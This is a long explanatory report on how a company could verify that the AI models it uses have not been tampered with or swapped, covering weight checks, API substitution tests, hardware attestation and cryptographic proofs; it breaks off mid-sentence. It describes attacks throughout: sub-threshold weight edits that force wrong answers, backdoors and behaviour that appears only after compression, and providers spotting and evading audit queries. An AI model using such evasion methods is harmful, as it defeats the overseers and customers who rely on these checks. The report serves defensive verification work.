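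Compressed models can also be hard to reproduce because some compression methods first run the model on sample text, called calibration data, to estimate which weights matter most. When Liu and Tsai repeated this step with the same text, none of the 186 sets of estimates matched the publisher's exactly. Using the new estimates changed 141 of the compressed model's 335 weight tables. Publishers therefore have to supply the original estimates if they want others to reproduce their files.

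### Telling tampering from rounding

When an exact match is impossible, the size of the differences may still reveal tampering. Liu and Tsai measured each changed weight by

d = |Δw| / σ

where Δw is the difference between the two copies and σ is the standard deviation of the weights in the same table. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, harmless rounding altered 0.22% of the weights, with a median d of 0.014. Changing a stored 4-bit number by one step gave a median of about 0.27, roughly 20 times as large. The researchers therefore counted the weights in each table with d above 0.1.

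This test reliably detected one-step changes to 0.02% of the weights in the main 4-bit format if the checker knew which two build environments to compare. The detection limit ranged from 0.005% to 0.05% across the formats tested. A checker who didn't know the environment had to allow for more harmless variation, which raised the limit to about 0.2%. At that limit, nearly two million of 1.1 billion weights could be changed without detection. A separate test of the largest single difference could detect even one altered weight if the change was as large as the format allowed.

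Some changes escaped every statistical test. About 4.7 million weights had such small steps that an attacker could alter them all without detection, though this would have relatively little effect. Targeted changes were more serious. Liu and Tsai made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot" while keeping every edit below the threshold, and the method worked on two of the three prompts they tried. They didn't test a security tool, but one wrong answer from Larkfield's log reader at the right moment might be enough for an intruder.

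An exact rebuild would catch any such edit, because even one changed bit produces a different hash. Checking a random sample is a poor substitute. If an attacker has altered m of a model's N blocks and Larkfield rebuilds k of them at random, its chance of finding at least one altered block is

P = 1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k) ≈ 1 − e^(−km/N)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k blocks from n, and the approximation holds when k is a small share of N. A model with seven billion parameters has about 27 million blocks. To have a 95% chance of catching 100 altered blocks, Larkfield would need to check about 810,000. To catch one, it would have to check 95% of the model.

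Liu and Tsai propose that whoever compresses a model should sign a full list of the inputs and settings. Independent groups could then rebuild the file and post their results in a public log, so Larkfield wouldn't have to rebuild it itself. Liu and Tsai tested one compression program and mostly one family of models, so other tools may need other settings. An exact rebuild also can't reveal a problem in the original weights, including behaviour designed to appear only after compression.

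### Model files that run code

Loading a model should only read numbers into memory, but with some file formats it can also run code. Pickle, a common Python format, stores instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can call other functions on the computer. A malicious file can therefore run an attacker's code before anyone uses the model. *Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security* warns that such code could steal data or alter the software a company is building.

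Safetensors, a newer format, stores the weights without executable instructions. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends such formats, along with loading options that accept only weights, and says they rarely have significant drawbacks. These measures stop the file from running code as it loads but don't show whether the weights themselves are sound.

Scans of public model hubs can flag harmless files and miss malicious ones. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) searched model repositories with YARA, a tool that looks for patterns associated with malware. On Hugging Face, 2,562 repositories, or 6.98% of those studied, matched at least one pattern. Most matches were signs of virtual machines or particular file types, not confirmed malware, so the true share of malicious repositories is probably far lower. The Australian Cyber Security Centre cites research from 2025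 in which malicious model files continued to pass the security checks of popular sharing sites.

### Controlling updates

Larkfield should also decide when new versions reach its machines. According to Anthropic, the standard installation of Claude Code updates itself in the background, but customers can choose a delayed release channel or turn automatic updates off. Larkfield could then pin its tools by specifying the exact version and hash its machines may install. It could keep approved files on its own server, called a mirror, and have developers install only from there. A mirror also preserves old copies for comparison if the vendor later reports a breach.

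Waiting before installing a new version gives other people time to discover problems. A one-day wait would have protected Larkfield from the malicious Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace, which was available for about 11 hours. Socket, a software security company, reports that npm has introduced a minimum release age, a setting that delays the installation of new versions. Waiting does little against tampering that stays hidden for months, and it wouldn't work if every customer waited and nobody else examined the release.

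Waiting to install updates also delays security fixes. Once a vendor publishes a fix, attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. If Larkfield waited a week for each of ten security fixes a year, it could be exposed for up to 70 days a year to flaws that attackers could find this way. Thoughtworks recommends a short review period for ordinary updates and a faster route for urgent, verified fixes. An attacker could label a malicious release as urgent to use the faster route, so Larkfield should still check the signature and confirm the fix through a separate channel, such as the vendor's security team.

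Limiting what each tool can reach reduces the damage if a bad release passes every check. The coding agent can work in a restricted environment with short-lived credentials and no access to live payment systems. The log reader needs to read logs and send alerts, but it doesn't need open internet access or permission to change anything. Those limits would make it much harder for a malicious log reader to steal data, but it could still fail to report an intrusion.

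## How can a customer test whether an API serves the promised model?

Larkfield's reviewer runs on the vendor's servers, and Larkfield reaches it through an API, an interface that lets one company's software send requests to another's. Larkfield therefore has no model file to hash and can judge the model only by its answers. If the model's weights are public, statistical tests can usually detect a complete swap for less than a dollar, but they often miss light compression or a substitute that handles only a small share of requests. If the weights are secret, as they are for the strongest models, Larkfield can only compare the service's current answers with its past ones or with another host's.

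### What a test has to measure

Zhou and colleagues define service integrity as requiring the service's answers to match the contracted model's within a tolerance, and the bill to match the tokens used. Both conditions cover everything the model generates, including the hidden reasoning that many models produce before they answer. Customers are billed for these hidden tokens, which often outnumber visible ones by more than ten to one, so comparing answers can't verify the bill. It can only test the model's identity on a sample of prompts, and a model that misbehaves on rare inputs, such as one with a backdoor, can pass.

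### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated the question as a two-sample test, a standard statistical method for deciding whether two sets of data could have come from one source. The customer chooses 20 to 25 prompts that resemble its own work. It collects about ten answers to each prompt from the service and ten from reference weights, a trusted copy of the model. Software then calculates

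T = K(R, R) + K(H, H) − 2K(R, H)

where R is the set of reference answers, H is the set from the hosted service, and K is the average number of positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. If one distribution produced both sets, answers match across the sets about as often as within them, and T is close to zero. If the service runs a different model, answers match less often across the sets, and T rises.

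Some difference will arise by chance. To allow for this, the software can repeatedly pool all the answers, split them at random into two new sets and recalculate T. If the real T is larger than 95% of the shuffled values, the customer concludes that the service differs from the reference. A service that runs the promised model would still fail this test about one time in twenty.

A test's power is its chance of detecting a real difference. In simulations with about ten answers per prompt, the median power was 77.4% against compressed and watermarked versions of a model. The test nearly always detected a swap for an unrelated model, but it detected a swap between the small and large versions of Llama 3.1 only 75% of the time. It was weak at distinguishing 32-bit from 16-bit weights, a difference most customers would accept.

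After Gao and colleagues trained a model further on computer code, the test could usually detect the change from the model's continuations of Wikipedia passages. This is encouraging for a company worried about tampering, because retraining a model for one purpose may leave traces in unrelated answers. An attacker who made small, targeted edits to the weights might not leave such traces.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues also tested 31 endpoints, each of them one model at one provider, across nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights, and some differed more from the original than a different model would have. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The results don't show why the endpoints differed. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test and appeared to give less varied answers than the original. A changed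 setting could explain this as well as a changed model could. Liang had co-founded one of the nine companies, Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and says that Together AI did not learn of the research before publication.

### Testing with one answer per prompt

A dishonest provider might notice a customer asking the same question ten times, because that is unusual. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, avoided this by sending each prompt to the service only once. For each of 100 ordinary user prompts, they collected one answer from the service and 100 from the reference model. They scored every answer by how unlikely its tokens were under the reference model, then found where the service's answer ranked among the other 100. If the models are identical, the service's answer is equally likely to land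 at any rank, so the ranks across all the prompts should be spread evenly. Ranks that bunch together suggest that the service is running a different model.

In most trials, the test detected hidden instructions that switched off a model's safety rules. It was less reliable at detecting compressed models. Averaged over substitution rates from 0% to 100%, its power was between 39% and 64% for three models compressed to 4 bits. For two of the three compressed to 8 bits, it was about 5%, no better than the false-alarm rate. Programming prompts made detection harder for some models, which matters to a customer who sends only code. For one 4-bit model, average power fell from 39% to 14%. Zhu and colleagues did not test the method against a provider that knew how it worked.

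*Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, a separate evaluation, reaches a less favorable conclusion about tests of this kind. It found that comparing text takes many queries and fails to detect subtle substitutions. Some services also return the probabilities the model gave to its tokens, but tests based on these probabilities failed because of ordinary numerical variation between machines.

### Allowing for honest differences in settings

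Providers can run the same weights in different ways. They choose the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are, and may add repetition penalties or default instructions that customers never see. A test that accepts only one set-up may wrongly flag an honest provider.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test around this problem. It needs 200 answers from the service, one per prompt, and a copy of the weights. For each answer, software calculates

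z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

where sₜ is how surprising token t is to the promised model, Hₜ is how surprising a token at that point would be on average, and σₜ² is the variance of that surprise. A high z means that the promised model would have been unlikely to write the answer. The software then finds the single temperature that brings the scores for the whole batch closest to zero. This absorbs much of the effect of a provider's settings, since those shift all the answers together, whereas a substitute model adds individual answers that remain surprising. Finally, the software counts answers with z above 3 and compares the count with a limit based on 16 to 19 legitimate set-ups.

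On 26 endpoints that served the promised model, the test's false-alarm rate was never above 6.9%. When a substitute answered 10% of requests, the test's median power across 16 combinations of model, substitute and request settings was 99%, but in three combinations it was 42% or lower. The worst result was on long answers when the substitute was the previous release of the promised model, running on its developer's own platform. The test almost never detected that substitute, even when it answered a quarter of requests. Endpoints with 4-bit weights also passed the test on short answers.

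Mei and colleagues then recalibrated the two older tests to allow for the same range of honest settings. Neither detected any of the 10% substitutions. Mei and colleagues had developed a rival method and adapted and ran the older tests themselves, so the comparison may be somewhat unfair to those tests. It still suggests that the older tests are less powerful than published when a customer doesn't know a provider's settings.

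*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes another test, which estimates the share of requests a provider has rerouted and tries to distinguish substitution from harmless changes. The test flagged a complete replacement in 78% of trials and a small temperature change in 8%.

### Fingerprints from one-word answers

These tests mostly rely on public weights. But the method in *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) needs only a trusted host of the same model, such as the vendor's own API, so it is useful for checking a reseller of a closed model.

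Bruckner gave 165 models trivial tasks, such as naming a random number between 1 and 100. Models are bad at choosing randomly, and each tends to favor particular answers. Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47. Ten such tasks in four languages gave 40 sets of answers per model, which together formed its fingerprint.

The method's equal error rate was 7.3%. At that setting, it wrongly rejects 7.3% of genuine models and wrongly accepts 7.3% of impostors. A shorter version with about 120 queries had an equal error rate of 10.6%. These rates are good enough for screening but not for an accusation. If one endpoint in twenty served the wrong model, a 7.3% error rate would make about 60% of alarms false, so Larkfield should repeat a failed test before acting on it.

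Bruckner excluded models that always reason before answering, because their one-word answers come from a different process. This exclusion probably covers many of the models that a security tool would use. The substitutes in the trials were entirely different models, so the error rates are weak evidence of how well the test detects compressed copies or partial substitution.

| Test | What the customer compares against | Requests to the service | Measured performance | Main weakness |
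|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Public weights, or the service's earlier answers | About 250 | Median power 77.4%, with 5% false alarms by design | Honest differences in settings |
| Rank-based uniformity test | Public weights | 100 | Average power 39–64% for 4-bit copies, with 5% false alarms by design | 8-bit compression, and honest differences in settings |
| Single-token fingerprints | A trusted host of the same model | About 120 to 600 | Equal error rate 10.6% to 7.3% | Models that always reason first |
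| API-TAIL | Public weights | 200 | Median power 99% at 10% substitution, with at most 6.9% false alarms | Close relatives of the promised model |

### What an audit of resellers found

Resellers have a clear motive to substitute models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at the German research centre CISPA, identified 17 unofficial resellers whose services appeared in 187 academic papers. They sell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often to people in countries where the official services are unavailable. Fifteen of the 17 were run by individuals who did not clearly identify themselves.

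The researchers tested eight models at each of three of the 17 resellers. They used LLMmap, a tool that sends selected questions and matches the answers to a database of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases, the answers matched a model other than the one advertised. Two resellers offered GPT-5, but their answers looked like those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. Four of the 11 mismatches pointed to a larger or newer model from the advertised family, which is harder to explain as cost-cutting.

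To check how reliable these results were, Zhang and colleagues set up six services of their own, three that served the promised model and three that served a substitute. LLMmap wrongly flagged the promised model in 3% of trials and missed the substitute in 5%. Model equality testing had a similar false-alarm rate, 4.7%, but missed 18.7% of substitutes. If LLMmap was about as accurate on the real resellers, its errors alone would be very unlikely to produce 11 mismatches in 24. A match to another model is strong evidence, but not proof, because LLMmap can only match a service to models in its database.

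Passing an identity test did not guarantee good service. All three resellers' versions of Gemini-2.5-flash matched the right model, yet they answered only about 37% of questions correctly on a medical exam, compared with 84% for Google's own service. The researchers suspect that the resellers had disabled or reduced the model's reasoning to save money. Higher prices did not indicate better service. A reviewer with the same problem could pass an identity test but miss many more flaws, so Larkfield also needs to test its performance, for example with seeded flaws.

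The tests took place between September and December 2025. Their results don't apply to the other 14 resellers' models, or to buying directly from a leading vendor as Larkfield does. Because a reseller can change models at any time, Zhang and colleagues recommend repeating a few identity checks daily or every few thousand requests.

### How many queries are enough

Suppose each test query has a probability p of exposing a substitution. If the queries are independent, the chance that all n of them miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of detection, that has to be at most 0.05:

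(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For small p, this is roughly 3/p.

If the service sends 10% of requests to a substitute and the test detects half of the substitute's answers, p is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Larkfield then needs 59 queries, provided the test never raises a false alarm. If the service sends only 1% of requests to the substitute, p falls to 0.005 and Larkfield needs 598 queries.

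False alarms increase the number of queries the test needs. If the test wrongly flags 1% of genuine answers, an honest service has a 45% chance of at least one flag in 59 queries, so Larkfield would have to respond only when there are too many flags. With about 130 queries and an alarm at four or more flags, it would detect the 10% substitution 95% of the time and wrongly accuse an honest service about 4% of the time. API-TAIL similarly allowed between five and eight surprising answers out of 200 before raising an alarm, depending on the model and settings.

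The formula also assumes that the service chooses at random which requests to send to a substitute model. A provider might instead use the substitute only at busy times or for long prompts. If Larkfield sent all its queries on a quiet Sunday morning, it could miss a substitution that happens every weekday. It should vary the timing and type of its queries.

### When the provider recognises the test

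A dishonest provider could keep a copy of the promised model to answer any query it suspects is a test. If the provider recognised 90% of Larkfield's test queries, p in the example would fall from 0.05 to 0.005, and Larkfield would again need 598 queries.

Some testing methods may make this easier. To save queries, researchers have designed inputs that are especially likely to produce a different answer if someone has altered the model. Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026), in *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, proved that such inputs can't look exactly like ordinary ones. They defined an input's sensitivity as the probability that its answer changes under a modification drawn at random from a chosen set. Let Δ be the average sensitivity of the test inputs minus the average for ordinary inputs. Then

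TV(F, G) ≥ |Δ|

where F and G are the distributions of test inputs and ordinary inputs. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. The inequality holds because sensitivity is always between 0 and 1, and the average of such a quantity can't differ between two distributions by more than their total variation distance.

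A provider can exploit this by making an altered copy of the model, running each incoming query through both versions and treating the query as a test if the answers differ. When test and ordinary queries count equally, its average accuracy is (1 + Δ)/2. For the most sensitive of the five methods studied, Δ was about 0.42, which gives an accuracy of 71%.

Hoque and colleagues experimented on image classifiers, which assign each picture to a category. They trained detectors that needed only one run of the original model per query. When the provider knew which testing method the customer used, these detectors recognised 96–100% of the test images. The least sensitive method had a Δ of only 0.06, but its images were among the easiest to recognise. Much of the problem therefore came from other traces that the methods leave when they generate images, not from sensitivity.

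Once the provider filtered out the queries it recognised, the special images lost their advantage. To have a 95% chance of seeing ten changed answers, a customer needed 221 ordinary images, compared with about 2,600 special images for the best method and more than 700,000 for the worst. However, when the provider had trained its detector on the wrong method, 66 special images were enough. The researchers also designed a method that was harder to recognise, but it needed 216 queries, barely fewer than with ordinary images.

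The inequality applies to any kind of input, but detection rates and query counts may be very different for language models. For them too, ordinary requests are probably the safest tests when the provider may be dishonest. Larkfield could send old code changes from its usual account, mixed in with real reviews. Hoque and colleagues' detectors ignored account history and timing, which a real provider could also use.

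A provider could start a session with the promised model and switch to a cheaper one later. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) describes how the second model can pick up the first one's style from the conversation, so a classifier that uses only the text may miss the switch. Larkfield's coding agent works in long sessions, so single-question tests would not cover much of what it does.

### What remains for closed models

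If the vendor keeps the weights secret, Larkfield has no reference copy of the model. It can still save the service's answers to a fixed set of prompts and later test whether new answers to those prompts come from the same distribution. It has to use the same settings and model version each time, and should store the old answers where the vendor can't alter them.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheap way to check whether the model behind an API has changed. At the lowest temperature, a model almost always picks its most likely next token, so a small change to the model usually leaves the answer the same. But on a few prompts, two tokens are nearly tied, and even a tiny change can affect which one the model picks. To find these prompts, the researchers sent random short inputs three times each and kept those that produced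 more than one answer. This took fewer than 1,500 requests in most of the services they tested. Later, the customer repeats the chosen prompts and checks whether the mix of answers has changed. The method cost about a thirtieth as much as earlier ones that used only text, and the researchers tried it on 131 endpoints.

These prompts are useful because they are unusually sensitive, but that also means a dishonest provider might learn to recognise them, so the method is better suited to catching mistakes than deliberate deception. Chauvin and colleagues cite faults in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 that made some of Claude's answers worse. The faults went undetected for weeks, even though they affected 16% of requests to one model at their peak.

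Frequent testing also produces false alarms. A weekly test with a 5% false-alarm rate would give Larkfield two or three a year even if nothing changed. When a change is real, the test can't show whether it came from a planned update, new hardware, different hidden instructions or an attack. Larkfield would have to ask the vendor, and could stop relying on the reviewer for sensitive code until the vendor answered.

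A result of "no change" shows only that the service still behaves as it did when Larkfield saved the first answers. If someone had tampered with the model before then, the saved answers would reflect the tampering, and every later comparison would pass.

Some closed models are also available from a second host, such as a large cloud company. If the two hosts give matching answers, tampering on one host's servers becomes less likely. But both hosts received the model from the same vendor, so their answers would also match if the model was corrupt before it left the vendor. Differences are hard to interpret too. Bruckner found that GPT-4's answers on Microsoft's Azure and on OpenAI's own service differed almost as much as answers from two different models typically do, and noted that updated weights, approved compression or caching can cause such differences. To learn more about what is running,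 Larkfield would need technical evidence from the vendor.

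## What can a vendor prove about the service it runs?

A vendor that cooperates can give Larkfield much stronger evidence about a hosted model than Larkfield could gather alone. Zhou and colleagues surveyed 20 defences against providers. Customers can deploy only six of them by themselves, and none of the six is cryptographic or hardware-based. Five disguise or withhold sensitive parts of a prompt, and the sixth is model equality testing. None of the standards and laws that Zhou and colleagues reviewed requires vendors to let customers verify which model handled a request or how many tokens it used.

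A willing vendor can let customers check the software on its servers, let a trusted party re-run some of its answers, supply mathematical proofs, or sign a receipt for each request.

### Attestation by the hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor designed to shield a computation from the machine's operator. It can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of what software the machine is running. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, and NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describe the main parts of the process. For Larkfield it would work like this:

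1. The vendor publishes the source code of its serving software and a hash of the finished program. If the build is reproducible, anyone can confirm the hash.
2. When the server starts, the hardware hashes the software it loads. The result is called a measurement.
3. Larkfield's software sends the server a random number, so that the server can't reuse an old attestation.
4. The hardware signs the measurement and the random number with a key that traces back to the chip maker.
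5. Larkfield's software checks the signature and compares the measurement with the published hash. It sends the encrypted prompt only if they match.

Large models run mainly on graphics processors (GPUs), so the GPU has to supply signed evidence as well as the main processor.

These steps verify code that Larkfield can read, but the reviewer's weights are secret. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a solution in which public server software hashes the weights it loads and includes the hash in the signed evidence. Larkfield can trust the hash because it has checked the software that computed it. The hash doesn't reveal the weights, but it would show whether the reviewer runs the same model from month to month, and the same model for Larkfield as for an outside tester. An auditing program in another TEE could also run a benchmark on the secret weights and certify that the scores belong to the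 model with that hash.

The effect on speed is fairly small. Zhou and colleagues cite an overhead below 7% for most requests on NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, although *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cites about 20% for a chip of the same generation. In NVIDIA's own benchmarks, its newer Blackwell GPUs reached up to 98% of their normal speed. Switching hardware may be a bigger burden for a vendor. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that this kind of attestation needs particular GPUs and doesn't extend to Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium chips.

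TEEs also help vendors protect their own model weights. In a design from Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025), a server receives the key to the encrypted weights only after it passes attestation. An intruder or administrator who controls the rest of the machine can't simply copy the model.

### Attested services in 2026

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, an established example, runs AI requests from Apple devices. It combines attestation with servers that keep no data after answering, and Apple publishes the software images for outsiders to inspect. Google and Meta also run private AI clouds, according to *private ai clouds are the future of inference*. *OpenPcc* (2026) describes Google's privacy and security assurances as difficult to verify, because Google has published neither the source code nor a finished program that outsiders could examine. Attestation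 can show customers that secret software hasn't changed, but they still don't know what it does.

On 25 November 2026, OpenAI announced that it was testing a service called Private Inference with a small group of business customers. The service processes prompts in what OpenAI calls attested confidential environments, according to *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026). OpenAI lists the service as an alpha version and hasn't announced a price. IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步* reports that OpenAI also hasn't disclosed the technical design or a launch date. Anthropic and the research company Pattern Labs have published a design, but *OpenPcc* describes it as a high-level overview without an implementation that others could deploy.

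The Canadian vendor Cohere added similar protection to its Model Vault service in September 2026. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that Cohere plans to publish the full serving software so that independent auditors can check that it doesn't log or leak data.

Vendors of these services mainly promise privacy. A TEE can keep Larkfield's source code secret while running the wrong model, so Larkfield would also need the attestation to include a hash of the model's weights.

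### How attested services can still fail

Trust in an attestation depends on the chip maker's keys, firmware and hardware design. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) explains that a valid signature doesn't show whether an attacker has extracted the key from the chip. Researchers have documented physical attacks on these chips, including several published in late 2025. Such attacks are of little use to a remote hacker, but a dishonest vendor may have the servers in its own building.

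Software failures have caused more trouble so far. Phala, one of the providers that leaked prompts, sells TEE-protected inference, but Miller reports that the breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At another provider, NEAR AI, an attacker ran malicious code between 6 and 8 November by exploiting flaws in the approved software. An attestation would have correctly identified that software as the approved version, even though it was flawed. NVIDIA notes that attestation typically happens once, at startup, so it may not reveal what happens to a server later.

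Attested software can include remote access for the operator. *Is private inference real yet?* found in May 2026 that Phala's own model servers used images with this feature. The measurement covered it, so the attestation was accurate, but a customer had to read the software to discover the problem.

Few people do that reading professionally. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind these smaller providers, a 2025 review of a component that several of them share. Volunteers do much of the rest, and one group had warned since August about part of the weakness at NEAR AI but missed the two flaws that completed the attack.

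### Why honest machines give different answers

Another way to check a service is to run the same request on a trusted copy of the model and compare the answers. The answers often differ even when both machines run the same model correctly, because computers round the results of arithmetic and the order of the steps affects the rounding. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds to 1,010.

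A language model performs billions of such steps. Their order depends on the type of GPU, the software and how many other requests the server is processing. A tiny difference can change one token, and the model then continues from different text. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one model answered the same prompt 1,000 times at the lowest temperature and produced 80 different answers.

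### Re-running an answer with the same random numbers

Karvonen and colleagues' main method, Token-DiFR, avoids this problem by checking the vendor's answer directly instead of generating a new one. The verifier feeds the vendor's answer into a trusted copy of the model and works out which token the copy would have chosen at each point.

Models choose tokens partly at random, so the vendor and the verifier have to use the same random numbers. They do this by sharing a seed, a starting value from which software generates a fixed sequence of random-looking numbers. Many services then give each possible token i a score

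zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

where ℓᵢ is the model's own score for the token, T is the temperature and gᵢ is the random number for that token. The service picks the token with the highest z. The verifier recalculates the scores and measures

δ = z(verifier's choice) − z(vendor's choice)

If both chose the same token, δ is zero, as it was for more than 98% of tokens in honest runs. When rounding leads to different choices, δ is usually small. A different model makes δ nonzero more often or makes it larger. The verifier averages δ over many tokens and compares the result with the range for honest machines.

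In the researchers' experiments, this test distinguished a model compressed to 4 bits from an honest service almost perfectly within 300 tokens, less than a page of text. Milder compression, which affected only the model's working memory, took about 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. Differences between honest machines made the test weaker. When the researchers allowed for several types of hardware, the test needed a few thousand tokens to detect 4-bit compression in one 30-billion-parameter model, and the standard version couldn't reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0.

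The method requires no extra computation from the vendor, which only has to accept a seed and disclose how it chooses tokens. The verifier also needs little computation, because a model can process a finished answer several times faster than it can write one. Without a shared seed, the verifier can still test answers at temperature zero, where the model doesn't choose tokens randomly, but a dishonest vendor could then serve the right model only at that setting.

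A second method, Activation-DiFR, needs no shared seed. The vendor sends a compressed record of the model's internal values with each answer, and the verifier compares it with values from the trusted copy. Two tokens were enough to reveal 4-bit compression of the model. However, a vendor could write any answer and then run the correct model over that text to produce a matching record. If someone replaced the reviewer's warning with "no issues found", the answer could still pass.

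### Who can hold the secret weights

Both DiFR methods require the weights, so Larkfield couldn't use them itself on a closed model. A separate team at the vendor could, and it would catch mistakes and hacked servers as long as the intruder hadn't also reached the team's copy of the weights, but this wouldn't help if the vendor itself were dishonest. A cloud company that already hosts the model would be more independent, as would an outside auditor working on the vendor's premises. The vendor could also put the verifier's program and the weights in a TEE, so that no outsider would see the model.

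The verifier needs the prompts as well as the model's weights. If Larkfield doesn't want the verifier to read the source code in its prompts, it could limit the checks to test prompts. Larkfield would also need evidence that the verifier's weights are those of the model in the contract, such as a hash that the vendor published when it released the model.

### Proofs that keep the model secret

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party prove a statement without revealing the secret behind it. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) sets out how this works for a language model. The vendor first publishes a commitment, Com(W), which fixes the weights W without disclosing them. For every request x, it returns the answer y and a proof π. The customer's software then runs

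Verify(A, x, y, Com(W), π)

where A is the model's architecture, meaning the arrangement of its layers. The software accepts the proof only if there are weights that match the commitment and make the model produce y from x.

The customer has to trust the mathematics, the checking program and the source of the commitment, but doesn't need to trust a chip maker or re-run anything. *Sable* (2026) notes that anyone can recompute the commitment for an open-weight model from the public files. For a closed model, Larkfield would need an auditor to confirm that the vendor had committed to the right weights. *Hollow-LLM Attack* warns that a vendor could commit to weights that need almost no computation.

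The main obstacle is the time it takes to generate a proof. zkLLM, a well-known system, takes about 15 minutes to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer this way would take about 18 days. Song reports that a newer system, FlashProve, takes 71 to 93 times as long to generate a proof as a fast server takes to process the prompt. These systems also replace the model's normal arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, so they prove the output of a slightly different model from the one customers use.

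### Cheaper proofs from random samples

Vendors can save most of this cost by proving only a sample of the work. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, had the vendor commit to every internal value from a run of the model. The verifier picks a random value in the output and follows a random path back to the input. At each step it checks that

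aⱼ = φ(Σ wᵢⱼaᵢ)

where aⱼ is the value at one unit of the network, the aᵢ are the values that feed into it, the wᵢⱼ are the weights on those connections and φ is a fixed function. Checking isolated units worked poorly, because a substitute model's errors tended to appear only in the later layers. Following a path ties the answer to the customer's actual request.

This reduced proving time from minutes to milliseconds. The formal guarantee is much weaker, though, since it covers only substitutes whose behaviour differs substantially from the promised model's. The checks also reveal information about the model, so the method doesn't yet suit secret weights. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) describes another low-overhead scheme, which added 0.97% to the vendor's running time on LLaMA2. A trusted party must set it up, and its protection against wrong answers is statistical.

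Guo and colleagues designed IMMACULATE for closed models. The vendor commits to its full-precision weights in advance, then commits to a short record of the model's choices with each answer. An auditor sends requests that look like any other customer's and identifies itself only after an answer arrives. The vendor then has to prove how far the recorded run departed from a full-precision run of the committed model. Many large differences suggest a compressed or substitute model.

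The auditor can detect cheating without catching every bad answer. If the vendor cheats on 10% of requests and an audit has a 1% chance of detecting a bad answer, about 3,000 audits give a 95% chance of detecting at least one.

In tests, audits detected 1.3% to 10.3% of answers from 8-bit copies and 42% to 99% of answers from smaller substitute models. Guo and colleagues estimated fewer than one false alarm per 100,000 honest answers. Recording the model's choices slowed the service by 1% or less. Proving an audited answer took 400 to 900 times as long as producing it, which would be practical for a vendor to do for a few thousand requests. The prototype ran the proof step inside a TEE on an ordinary processor, so it still relied on a chip maker.

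IMMACULATE assumes a vendor that cheats to save money and does so on at least 10% of requests. An attacker who wanted to get one flaw past Larkfield's reviewer would tamper far less often. If only one answer in 10,000 were bad and each audit still detected 1% of the bad ones, Larkfield's auditor would need about three million audits for a 95% chance of catching one.

### How much cheating a sampled proof allows

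Song's FlashProve-Next produces proofs for individual answers from closed models, without changing how the vendor serves them. It checks randomly chosen pieces of the computation. If half of the work is wrong, the chance that 105 checks all miss the errors is 1 in 2¹⁰⁵. Even a vendor that tried 2⁶⁴ times to find a sample that misses the errors would almost certainly fail.

That strong guarantee applies only when at least half of the work is wrong. At the default settings, a vendor could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every answer and still pass. Lowering the threshold to 10% raises the total number of checks from 315 to 2,073 and the computation needed for proving about 6.6 times. Proving already takes too much computation at the looser setting. A version with 153 checks took 450 seconds of GPU time to prove an answer from a model with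 only 0.6 billion parameters, although an ordinary processor could verify the proof in about 10 milliseconds.

Song states that the system doesn't protect against small changes to an answer, which is a serious limitation for a security tool. Larkfield's reviewer might generate 5,000 tokens of hidden reasoning and then a 20-token verdict, so replacing the whole verdict would change only 0.4% of the tokens.

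It is also hard for a vendor to prove that its bills are accurate. Zhou and colleagues describe CoIn, a system that checks a vendor's count of hidden reasoning tokens but can't confirm that the contracted model generated them. Guo and colleagues argue mathematically that IMMACULATE would detect inflated token counts, but they didn't test this separately.

### A signed receipt for every request

A receipt takes far less computation than a proof. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes an addition to existing APIs that uses standard hashes and signatures. Larkfield's software would include a random number with its request and ask for a receipt. The vendor's software would hash the request and the answer, sign the two hashes together and return the signature. Larkfield's software would recompute the hashes from its own copies and check the signature.

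Many services send an answer in pieces as the model writes it. AEX links the pieces with a chain of hashes:

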